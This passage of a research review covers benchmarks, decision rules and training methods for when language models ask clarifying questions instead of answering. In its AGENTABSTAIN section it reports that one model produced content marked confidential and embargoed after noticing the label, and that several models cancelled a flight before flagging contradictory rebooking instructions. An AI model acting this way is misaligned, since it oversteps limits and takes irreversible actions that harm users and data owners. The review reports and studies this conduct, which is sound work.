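The proposed remedy, ClarifyAgent, splits the decision among several calls to the same model. One call extracts what the user has said, another predicts which of six types the user is, and others track the missing details and determine whether to ask. ClarifyAgent raised Qwen2.5-7B from 57.9% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B from 71.2% to 88.4%. Some of that gain may not carry over to real people, since ClarifyAgent sorts users into the same six types the benchmark simulates. Luo and colleagues tested it only on these two small models.

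#### When the request arrives in pieces

Users often reveal what they want bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) imitates this by splitting complete requests into pieces called shards. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first shard is just "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" A simulated user then reveals the other facts, at most one per turn. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will calculate 60 / 20 = 3 hours. Since eight snowballs melt every hour, the right answer is 60 / (20 − 8) = 5 hours.

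They gave 15 models 600 such requests, covering code, database queries, software commands, maths, table captions and summaries. Each model handled every request ten times in each of three formats: the original request, all the shards together as a list, and the shards one at a time. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the shards came one at a time. GPT-4.1's score on database queries, for instance, fell from 93.0% to 46.0%. When the shards came in a list, models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

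Across repeated runs, a model's aptitude, meaning its 90th-percentile score on a request, fell by only 16%. Its unreliability, the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores, more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but their success on a given attempt depended largely on chance.

Splitting a request into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem. When the user repeated everything at each turn, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose only from 59.1% to 65.3%, compared with 93.0% for the complete request. The performance of o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before they reply, dropped about as much as the other models' did.

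This test only partly measures whether models ask questions, because the simulated user keeps supplying information whether or not the model asks for it. A model could do well by waiting. Most failed because they answered too soon, then relied on the wrong answer when new facts came in.

Later work has found the same effect with other models. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), five models scored 14 to 22 points lower when requests came in pieces, and *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a drop of at least 31% before reducing it through training. But in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), some systems that look up documents before answering showed much of the loss as soon as the researchers reworded the question into conversational clues, even when all the clues came in one message.

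### Programming with missing requirements

A wrong guess can waste much more effort when the model is writing software. "Output the square of A + B" might mean (A + B)² or A² + B, and a program that computes the wrong one is useless. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems. The model was prompted either to ask one question or to write the code. If a question matched one of the deleted details, the model received the answer. Otherwise it was told that there was no ambiguity on that point.

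They use two measures. The *Turn-discounted Key Question Rate* (TKQR) gives credit for asking the right questions early:

TKQR = [ Σ *hᵢ* / log₂(*i* + 1), for *i* = 1 to *n* ] / [ Σ 1 / log₂(*i* + 1), for *i* = 1 to min(*n*, *K*) ].

Here *n* is the number of questions the model asks, *K* is the number of missing details, and *hᵢ* is 1 if question *i* uncovers a new one and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two details are missing and the model finds nothing with its first question, then finds both with its next two. The numerator is 0.63 + 0.50 = 1.13, the best possible value is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, and the TKQR is 0.69. But if three details are missing and the model finds one with its first question and then stops, its TKQR is a perfect 1.

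*Optimal Round Adherence* (ORA) is there to catch that:

ORA = exp(−(*r* − *R*)² / 2*σ*²), with *σ* ≈ 0.425*R*.

*R* is the ideal number of rounds, one for each missing detail plus one for writing the code, and *r* is the number the model used. The score is 1 if they match and 0.5 if *r* is off by half of *R*. The published scores don't quite fit this formula. If *r* includes the coding round, as *R* does, a model that never asked anything would average about 0.38, but two models that asked some questions scored much lower. The number of questions per task is easier to interpret, and the ideal is about 1.65.

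| Model | TKQR | ORA | Questions per task | Correct programs, details missing | Correct programs, full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.23 | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.26 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
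| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |

The models failed in different ways. Claude and Qwen3 rarely asked questions, even though asking was one of only two options the prompt gave them. Gemini asked more questions than it needed to, and many were about the wrong thing. DeepSeek asked roughly the right number of questions but still missed most of the deleted details.

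Letting Claude think before it replied slightly improved its programs when the requirements were complete, but it didn't lead to more or better questions. Fang and colleagues suggest that models use the extra reasoning to settle on one interpretation, when a short question would have resolved the ambiguity. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and Claude is the only model they ran both with and without thinking.

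Models were best at asking about missing units and numerical precision, and worst at noticing when a task didn't specify how to break ties, in what order to apply updates, or what belonged in a collection. When two details were missing, no model found both more than 8% of the time.

Some of these failures may not be failures to clarify. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers deleted a sample output from a task that asked for the shortest palindrome beginning with a given string, and the model wrote a program that produces longer palindromes than necessary. The task still said "shortest", so the model had misread a clear instruction. The original problems are also public, so a model that remembered one from training could fill in the missing detail without asking.

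### Agents on longer tasks

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from long tasks that agents carry out with software tools. They then ran agents on each altered task to see whether the missing detail mattered. Of the 285 tasks they kept, 121 always failed without it, 94 had mixed results, and in 70 the agent could reliably work it out. The agents had a tool for asking a simulated user, who knew the full original instructions. This is how often they used it:

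| Model | Tasks across many tools | Office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

These rates are far higher than those in Su and Cardie's test, probably because a tool for asking constantly reminds models that they can ask. The rates also depend on the type of task. Sonnet 4.5 asked in most of the office tasks but hardly ever in code repair, which fits its low rate in ClarifyCodeBench.

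Whether agents noticed a missing detail depended on how it was removed. Replacing a file name with "the file" could cause more trouble than deleting it, because agents often made a confident wrong assumption about what the vague phrase meant. Instructions easily changed whether agents asked. Over 300 runs, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described the user as sitting there waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive.

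The questions were often flawed. A judge model found a problem with what the agent asked about in 35% to 47% of the runs with questions. It also marked down 97% of GPT-5.2's runs for the quality of the questions, mostly because the agent had bundled several into one, although some users might prefer that to a string of interruptions. In most cases, asking didn't raise the success rate to the level reached with complete instructions, even though the user could have supplied every missing detail. On tasks that spanned many tools, Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of tasks without the user's help, 78% with it and 100% with complete instructions.

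A high rate of asking can also hide poor judgement, because an agent that always asks will catch every unclear task. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 263 pairs of tasks. In one version, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other version changes one thing, such as removing a necessary detail, so that the agent should stop and either refuse or ask for clarification. The agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always stopping scores 0%, and choosing at random is expected to score at most 25%.

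The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but stopped on only 59.1% of those where they should stop. Newer models didn't always score higher: GPT-5 scored 49.6%, GPT-5.2 fell to 42.9% and GPT-5.5 reached 52.5%.

Two of the eight scenarios are close to ordinary clarification. When the instruction lacked a necessary detail, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 69.4%. When the requested action was ambiguous, GLM-5 scored highest, at 53.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 33.3%. Each scenario has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model tried them once, so gaps of about ten points between models mean little.

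Some agents clearly noticed the problem but went ahead. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. Seven models noticed too late, cancelling a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A clarifying question at that stage can't recover the seat. The benchmark doesn't score how useful a question is, and a flat refusal earns as much as a good question, so it mainly tests how well agents notice problems and decide whether to proceed.

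### Pictures that can't settle the question

Sometimes the user doesn't have the missing information either, and the model needs them to do something, such as move the blocks hiding a toy. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 models that accept images ask for such help. (Harfi and colleagues' ProactBench is a different test.) The pictures include hidden objects, blurred photographs, unhelpful camera angles and half-finished sketches. The model chooses from a list containing four possible answers, "I do not know", and suggestions such as moving the blocks to the left. If it picks a suggestion, it gets a new picture.

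The models identified the object in 79.8% of cases when they saw a clear picture from the start, but in only 17.5% when they had to request one. For objects hidden behind blocks, the scores were 98.3% and 8.2%, and GPT-5.2 scored zero on the hidden objects. Its overall score of 24.8% is inflated by one set of cropped photographs, on which it got 93.6% without requesting anything. De Min and colleagues suspect that it had seen those photographs in training. Its average on the other six sets is about 13%.

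A few of the models picked suggestions fairly often, so the researchers replaced the sensible suggestions with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the picture was a sketch. Three of the six models they examined closely then chose suggestions much less often. The other three kept choosing them, and LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna's rate rose from 37% to 49%. These three were avoiding the answer "I do not know" and had little ability to tell which suggestions would help.

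Hints made the models much more likely to request a new view, but average accuracy rose only to 25.8%, no better than picking at random. In 16% of cases, they kept requesting new views until they ran out of turns and never named the object.

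## When should a model ask rather than answer?

A model should ask a clarifying question when the expected benefit of the user's reply outweighs the drawbacks of asking. The benefit depends on how likely the model's best guess is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong answer would do. Asking takes the user's time and patience, can delay the task, and sometimes intrudes on the user's privacy. How often a model asks is therefore not enough to judge whether it asks too little or too much.

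### The expected-value rule

Suppose a user wants to know when Luigi's opens on Friday, in the town with two restaurants of that name. The model puts the probability that the user means the one on Mill Street at 0.7, and the one by the station at 0.3. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −0.5, since the user may turn up to a locked door. Answering for Mill Street at once has an expected value of

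0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.55.

If the model asks which restaurant the user means, it can then give the right answer, which scores 1, minus a penalty for asking, *c*. Answering without asking has an expected score of 0.55, so asking is better if *c* is less than 0.45.

The model could also give both opening times in one reply. The user has to read more and pick out the right line, so this reply might be worth 0.8, and asking is then better only if its penalty is less than 0.2. Many factual questions can be handled this way. Su and Cardie's test checked only for a clarifying question, so it would give a model no credit for such a reply. Covering both possibilities doesn't always work, though, since a booking agent, for example, can't sensibly reserve a table at both restaurants.

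When the only alternative to asking is to answer with the best guess, which is right with probability *p*, asking pays if

*c* < (1 − *p*) × (value of a right answer − value of a wrong answer).

At *p* = 0.95, the limit in the restaurant example falls to 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075, and almost any interruption outweighs the benefit of asking. But the limit rises with the stakes. If the model is about to delete a folder and deleting the wrong one is worth −5, the limit at the same *p* is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3.

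This limit assumes that the user's reply resolves the ambiguity. If it does so only with probability *q*, and the model otherwise falls back on its best guess, the limit is multiplied by *q*. In the first example, a question that works half the time is worth asking only if its penalty is below 0.225. A model that writes poor questions, as many of Pu and colleagues' agents did, should therefore ask fewer.

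The model also needs a realistic estimate of *p*. The models in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle task lacked one, since their probabilities hardly changed when their errors became much more common. A model that estimates *p* at 95% but is right only 70% of the time will not ask a question if the penalty for asking is above 0.075, although it should accept a penalty of up to 0.45.

### Ambiguity depends on the model too

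A user's reply to a clarifying question is useful only if it could change what the model does next. Asking is therefore less useful when the model can give only one answer, even if the request is ambiguous. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Some models may be able to give both answers and others only one.

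A question's *world ambiguity* is the number of correct answers it allows, and its *model ambiguity* is the number of those answers that a particular model can give. Tang and colleagues base a policy on model ambiguity. The model should abstain if it can give no correct answer, answer if it can give one, and ask which one the user wants if it can give two or more.

Their method, CircleClar, estimates this number by having the model check its own candidate answers. The model first lists every answer it finds plausible, and repeats this several times. For each candidate, say Sterling Holloway, it rewrites the question so that only that answer would be right, for example by adding "in the 1967 animated film". It then answers the rewritten question several times. The candidate stays on the list only if it is the most common answer and comes up often enough. This removes many invented answers,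 but not false ones that the model gives consistently.

The researchers tested four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.5, on factual questions and database queries. On the factual questions, larger models could generally give more of the correct answers, but even the best fell well short of giving them all. Most existing methods for detecting ambiguity did little better than chance when scored against each model's knowledge. CircleClar was the best overall at choosing between answering, asking and abstaining, though the comparison favours it somewhat because the researchers defined the right choice by the same count that CircleClar estimates. Explaining the policy to the models in a prompt brought little consistent improvement over ordinary instructions.

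This is a problem for datasets like AmbigQA, which Su and Cardie used, because they label a question "ambiguous" once for all models. A model that can name only one actress who played Annie makes a different mistake from one that can name three and picks one without saying so. Training the first model to ask would teach it to ask questions when it often couldn't use the replies. Fairer labels would be specific to each model, and researchers would have to update them whenever the model learned more or gained a search tool. Pu and colleagues came closer by running agents on each altered task to see whether the missing detail mattered.

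However, failure to recognize ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of the cases in which Su and Cardie found that models didn't ask for clarification. GPT-4.1 hardly ever asked, even though it could label most of the ambiguous questions correctly.

It is also doubtful that a model should always answer when it knows only one of the possible answers. Suppose a model knows there are two *Jungle Book* films, but knows who voiced the snake only in the 2016 one, and thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the user means that film. Answering at once is worth 0.55, as before. If the model asks, it can answer correctly 70% of the time and otherwise admit that it doesn't know, which we can value at 0. Asking is then worth 0.7 before any penalty for the extra turn, so it is worthwhile if that penalty is less than 0.15. The model could avoid the extra turn by naming the film in its answer, so that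 a user who meant the other one notices. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out readings a model recognises but can't answer.

### Questions that pay off later

Some questions do nothing for the current request but help with later ones. An assistant arranging a user's evening could ask whether they dislike crowded or loud events. Without that knowledge, it might accept an invitation to one next month while the user is offline. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, extend the expected-value rule to such cases. They define the value of a policy for asking, π, as

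*V*(π) = E[*U*(τ; *I\**, π)] − *C*(π).

Here τ is a future task, *I\** is the user's true preference, *U* is how well the agent's action suits that preference, and *C* is the penalty for asking questions. E is the average over the tasks this user is likely to bring. The agent isn't given *I\** or the future tasks, so it has to estimate which preferences are worth asking about.

The ATRBench benchmark has 20 simulated users with 284 hidden preferences in all, covering areas such as travel, shopping and scheduling. Each user first works through about 28 everyday tasks with the agent, which may ask extra questions. The user never volunteers the hidden preferences but reveals one if the agent asks about it. The user then goes offline, and the agent handles about 14 new tasks, each of which depends on one of the preferences. Only the agent's first relevant decision counts, because nobody is there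 to correct it.

Wu and colleagues ran eight models under four conditions. These are the shares of later tasks that five of them handled correctly:

| Model | No guidance | Told it may ask about lasting preferences | Told to ask in every session | Given the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.1% | 32.0% | 26.5% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 13.3% | 24.9% | 88.6% |
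| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.0% | 21.2% | 23.9% | 89.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4% | 21.3% | 18.2% | 82.5% |

The models could nearly always do the right thing once they knew the preference. Allowing them to ask questions changed little, because only the two Gemini models then asked with any frequency. When instructed to ask in every session, seven of the eight models asked around one question per session, but only 6% to 10% of those questions were about a hidden preference. A typical user would have answered 28 questions for the agent to learn roughly two of 14 preferences.

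In the restaurant example, each question carries a penalty of 0.2, and a right decision is worth 1.5 more than a wrong one. If only one question in ten reveals a preference, each preference must add at least 2 to make up for the penalties, so it has to correct at least two later decisions. A rule about crowds could plausibly do that, but a preference about one kind of purchase is much less likely to.

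The benchmark probably exaggerates how much an assistant loses by not asking. Wu and colleagues kept only preferences that conflict with what a helpful agent would do by default, and discarded test tasks that an uninformed agent could usually get right. Real users also have many preferences that match the default. The 6% to 10% figure may also be too harsh, because a sensible question about something outside the hidden list counts as a miss. For more than a quarter of the preferences, none of the earlier tasks involved the relevant kind of action, so the agent had no natural opportunity to ask.

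The main score counts correct decisions and subtracts nothing for the questions asked, so it measures only the benefit in the formula. Wu and colleagues warn that a system trained only to learn users' preferences could ask intrusive questions and keep personal information for longer than users expect. They recommend letting users change and delete what it has stored.

### How questions change the way people check answers

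People may also check an answer less carefully after a clarifying question. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people recruited online. Each participant used an assistant for three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip to New York. Half the participants received a recommendation straight away, while the other half first answered two clarifying questions.

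Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with an open preference. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether they wanted to fit it themselves. Every participant saw one correct response and two that each broke a single requirement. A faulty response might respect the user's wish to fit the lock themselves but recommend one that takes two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot each fault by comparing the response with the requirements listed on screen. Zheng and colleagues prepared all the paragraphs in advance, so the two groups read very similar texts.

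The table gives the main results. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the questions had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | No questions | After two questions | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the response unchanged | 46% | 60% | 0.024 |
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
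| Accepted a faulty response unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Time reviewing the response | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | 0.003 |
| Time deciding what to change | 81.0 s | 60.4 s | 0.024 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0.043 |
| Felt the assistant understood them, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 0.020 |
| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 0.009 |
| Left the faulty paragraph as it was | 57% | 66% | 0.12 |
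| Named the fault in a written request | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the fault | 50% | 40% | 0.075 |
| Opened a source | 46% | 37% | 0.22 |

The last four differences were not significant, and neither were the differences in trust, how useful people found the responses, or how mentally demanding they found the checking. Participants who had answered questions were more confident overall about using the response as it stood (68.1 against 61.1 out of 100), but the difference was not significant for faulty responses alone.

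The questions made people more likely to accept any response. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct responses and 13 for faulty ones, so people were about as good as before at telling the two apart. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. Without questions, the assistant picked a preference at random, and participants asked for changes because of taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% after questions. A participant who missed a problem with the delivery date might still have rejected the response because they disliked the style of lock. If the assistant had first asked which style they wanted, the same participant would have accepted the response and been counted as accepting a faulty one. The study is therefore better evidence that people accept more responses after questions than that they overlook more faults.

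In the group that answered questions, the assistant asked about two of the three parts of each decision. More worryingly, these participants accepted the response 60% of the time when the fault was in one of those two parts, compared with 43% when it was in the third. They also named the fault less often (23% compared with 37%). Both differences were significant, but the difference in how many said they had noticed the fault (37% compared with 43%) was not.

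Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may feel they have dealt with a topic once they have discussed it, or that they may read a paragraph less critically when it reflects a choice they have just made. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the paragraphs on topics the assistant had asked about were also the ones that followed the user's wishes. Either way, a user who says they want to fit the lock themselves has not confirmed that it will arrive on time. The researchers propose that systems run extra checks on the parts of an answer they asked the user about, since users may check those parts less.

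Participants said answering the questions took little effort (2.8 out of 7) and rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10. But these questions were unusually good. The researchers had generated three candidates for each topic with GPT-5, chosen the ones they rated highest, and given each question two ready-made options that explained the trade-off. Vague or repeated questions would probably be more of a burden. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work on search systems in which high-quality clarifying questions improved people's searches and low-quality ones hindered them.

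We can roughly estimate how much the drop in checking should count against asking. Suppose one response in five contains such a fault, and accepting it instead of having it fixed loses 1.5. A 13-percentage-point rise in acceptance adds 0.2 × 0.13 × 1.5, or about 0.04, to the expected loss from asking. That is small compared with a limit of 0.45, but about half of a limit of 0.075. The loss would be larger for medical or financial advice, where an unnoticed fault can do far more damage. It might also differ for other kinds of mistake, since the main study included only broken requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement and only one identified a factual error. Participants also faced no real consequences, and people might check more carefully when spending their own money.

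### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its guidance on asking is based on much the same considerations as the expected-value rule. A version from early 2025 listed stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions "when appropriate" as a guideline, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines are the weakest kind of instruction in the document, and the context of a conversation alone can override them.

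By October of that year, OpenAI (2025) was also recommending questions to prevent harmful misunderstandings. Its example is an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. The model should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate.

Agents can't stop for every missing detail. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company expects them to fill in details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. They should prefer reversible actions and avoid unpleasant surprises, but weigh this against finishing the task quickly. A mistake that the user can easily undo does less harm, so the agent can guess more often.

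OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists, as one aim, that models should use good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform a model's view of what the user wants. Such context can replace a question. If a stored memory shows that the user always eats at the Luigi's on Mill Street, the model's probability for that restaurant might rise from 0.7 to 0.95.

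According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), when a request remains ambiguous, the model should cover all the readings if possible, and ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. OpenAI also wants the model to check with users about some clear requests, if it predicts that they might regret them on reflection. Before sending an angry email, for instance, the model can point out that the user might regret it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision.

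According to Mowshowitz, the Claude Constitution, Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, puts more emphasis on character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action. Both companies have built clarifying questions into products. Zheng and colleagues cite the documentation for OpenAI's deep research tool and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents.

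## Why do models answer instead of asking, and can training change that?

Models often answer unclear requests because their training rewards an immediate answer and contains few examples of questions. Further training can make them ask much more often, but it less reliably teaches them which requests need a question. Most training experiments use models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading chatbots, and most simulate the user.

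### Three proposed causes

In preference tuning, raters usually judge only the model's next reply. If a user asks who played Annie, a reply that names an actress looks complete, while "Which film do you mean?" helps only after the user responds, and the raters don't see that later turn. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that this teaches models to guess.

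Training data offers some support for the idea that preference training discourages models from asking questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) examined UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons between model responses, and found questions in 13.8% of the preferred responses and 18.4% of the rejected ones. A model made these comparisons, so they don't show what human raters prefer.

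Shaikh and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B on this data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. They tested it on emotional support conversations. The longer they trained it, the less its questions and acknowledgements matched where human supporters had used them. But clarifying questions didn't become rarer, making up 0.5% of the model's messages before DPO and 0.9% after, a difference within the margin of error. The figure for the human supporters was 3.1%. DPO may have worsened the timing of the model's questions, but it can't be the main reason the model asked so few.

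Instruction-tuning data may be a second cause. In UltraChat, the dataset used for Mistral, the assistant asks a question in only 11.8% of samples. Adding examples of questions doesn't always help. Before its main training, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on about 1,300 conversations that included clarification, but the model still asked nothing when tested on unclear financial questions. The habit may also start earlier, since *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models lean toward following instructions before any instruction tuning.

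The third proposal is that models behave as if they already had *common ground* with the user, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions. People build common ground through "grounding", for example by checking what someone meant. The 2023 experiment had GPT-3.5 write the expert's next message at each point in conversations from emotional support, English lessons and charity fundraising. Its messages were 77.5% less likely than the human experts' to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In one lesson, a student says she is the leader of her class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?", while GPT-3.5 congratulates her.

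The 2025 follow-up looked at real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat, in which users sought or offered clarification in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%. The paper's conclusion that models clarify a third as often as people rests on comparing assistants with users, who have different jobs. In a comparison set where people played the assistant, they also clarified in 2% of their turns. Users did correct misunderstandings more often with the models, in 18% of their turns compared with 3% with human assistants, though the requests in the two settings weren't the same.

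Presuming common ground is the behaviour to be explained, and either of the first two causes could produce it. The training experiments test those causes better because they change what the model learns from.

### Judging a reply by what happens next

Zhang and colleagues changed when the rating takes place. Suppose three simulated users ask who played Annie, each with a different film in mind. The method works as follows:

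1. The model produces several candidate replies, some of them direct answers and some clarifying questions.
2. Each simulated user responds to each question according to the film they mean.
3. The model gives each user a final answer.
4. A candidate's score is the share of users who end up with the right answer. Naming the 1982 actress scores 1/3, while "Which film?" scores 2/3 if the model then answers two users correctly.
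5. DPO trains the model toward the higher-scoring candidate. A direct answer wins any tie, to discourage needless questions.

The test used AmbigQA, with F1 measuring how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones. Llama 3 8B scored 24.8 when it always answered directly and 31.5 after fine-tuning on examples of clarifying questions. Ranking candidate questions by their results later in the conversation raised the score to 36.5. Ranking the same candidates with a standard reward model, trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, gave a score of 30.9.

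This is the most direct evidence for the first cause, since only the ranking method changed. But it shows that rating single replies is a poor way to pick the best question, which is slightly different from showing that it favours answers over questions. The single-reply rankings also helped the other two models, Llama 2 and Gemma, a little.

These versions asked about every request, and they improved about as much on clear requests as on ambiguous ones. Asking first raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 with direct answers to 42.9 on clear questions, and from 19.2 to 31.7 on ambiguous ones. The simulated user has seen the correct answer, so its reply may contain hints that a real user couldn't give. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer itself, but that wouldn't catch every hint.

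Another version, built on Llama 2, could choose whether to ask for clarification. It asked on about 56% of the questions and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the researchers picked the same share of questions at random. Its choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random choice. This suggests that the model had learned to ask clarifying questions but had learned very little about when to ask them. No people took part in the tests.

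#### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to longer conversations about writing, programming and maths. For each candidate reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward is the average, over these possible futures, of

task success − length penalty + interactivity,

where a judge model scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. The other first asks about the user's requirements. A judge rating only the immediate reply for helpfulness gave the code a higher score, but the question scored higher on a reward based on future turns and led to a correct program.

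Training started from Llama 3.1 8B, and the main baseline was that same model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions. Compared with the baseline, training raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 11.0% to 13.0%, the share of correct maths answers from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the documents' word-overlap score from 35.0 to 36.8. Interactivity improved much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on the writing task, but the training had directly rewarded it.

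Training also made the model ask for clarification more often when requests were clear. On Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the trained model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%, but also on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. Since the test has far more clear questions than ambiguous ones, about 80% of the trained model's requests for clarification were needless, hardly better than the original model's 82%. GPT-4o asked far less often, and about 68% of its requests were needless. This version of CollabLLM had been trained on programming, so the tendency to ask carried over to a new task much better than the ability to tell when asking was necessary.

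In a user study, 201 participants each wrote a document with CollabLLM, the original model or the prompted model. Those using CollabLLM rated their satisfaction 17.6% higher and finished 10.4% faster than those using the original model. They also took 15.6% less time than those using the prompted model, which one participant complained "asked me the same questions over and over". The study required at least eight turns, so it didn't test whether people welcome questions when they want a quick answer.

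### Learning from questions that helped

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on its own best questions. The researchers give a simulated user a detailed personality, which they show to GPT-4 but not to the model being trained. GPT-4 writes an ideal response to the user's request. The model then holds ten practice conversations with the user, asking up to three questions in each. The researchers keep the conversation that makes GPT-4's response most probable according to the original model, fine-tune on it, and repeat the process with the improved model.

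After two rounds of training, GPT-4 as judge preferred the trained Mistral 7B's responses to the original's in 72% of cases. Better questions explain only part of this gain, and much of it came from learning to use what the user had said. When the original model wrote the final response using the trained model's conversations, its win rate was 57%, which fell to 50% after a third round. Training also had to include final answers, because a model trained only on questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking.

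STaR-GATE treats every request as a reason to ask questions, so it has no results for clear requests. All the users were simulated. With two other models simulating the user, the best win rates were 65% and 62%.

Huang, Chen and colleagues used a simpler reward in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025). They took professional writing tasks and hid the expert's procedure and the required format. Qwen2.5-7B could ask a simulated user up to five questions, and it earned 1 point for each question whose answer drew on the hidden text and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o then wrote the document, and a judge model checked it against a list of requirements.

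Documents based on the trained model's questions met 65% of the requirements, compared with 50% for the original Qwen. Fine-tuning the original model on example conversations lowered its score to 46%, which is further evidence that a shortage of examples isn't the whole problem.

Three people also compared the trained model with OpenAI's o3-mini on 30 tasks. They preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of comparisons and o3-mini's in 20%. For the resulting outlines, they preferred the trained model's in 50% and o3-mini's in 22%. The paper's headline figures of 42% and 28% are the differences between these percentages.

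Some of the questions would be strange to receive, however. For a primary school maths plan, the trained model asked, "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework" that adapts to how engaged the pupils are, which sounds like a teacher asking a chatbot for help. A broad question like this can earn the reward because it only has to touch on some part of the hidden text. The human raters were looking for questions that would inspire a brainstorming session, so their preference doesn't show that the questions were quick or easy to answer. Every task had something hidden and the reward never penalised asking, so again the results don't cover clear requests.

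### Rewarding the question and the decision to ask

CIGAsk, the September 2026 method from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, has separate rewards for asking a useful question and for asking at the right time. The first is *counterfactual information gain*. It measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, *y\**, according to a frozen copy of the model:

*IG* = ln *P*(*y\** | conversation with the reply) − ln *P*(*y\** | conversation without the reply).

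This is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The researchers limit it to between −0.5 and 2, then multiply it by 0.3.

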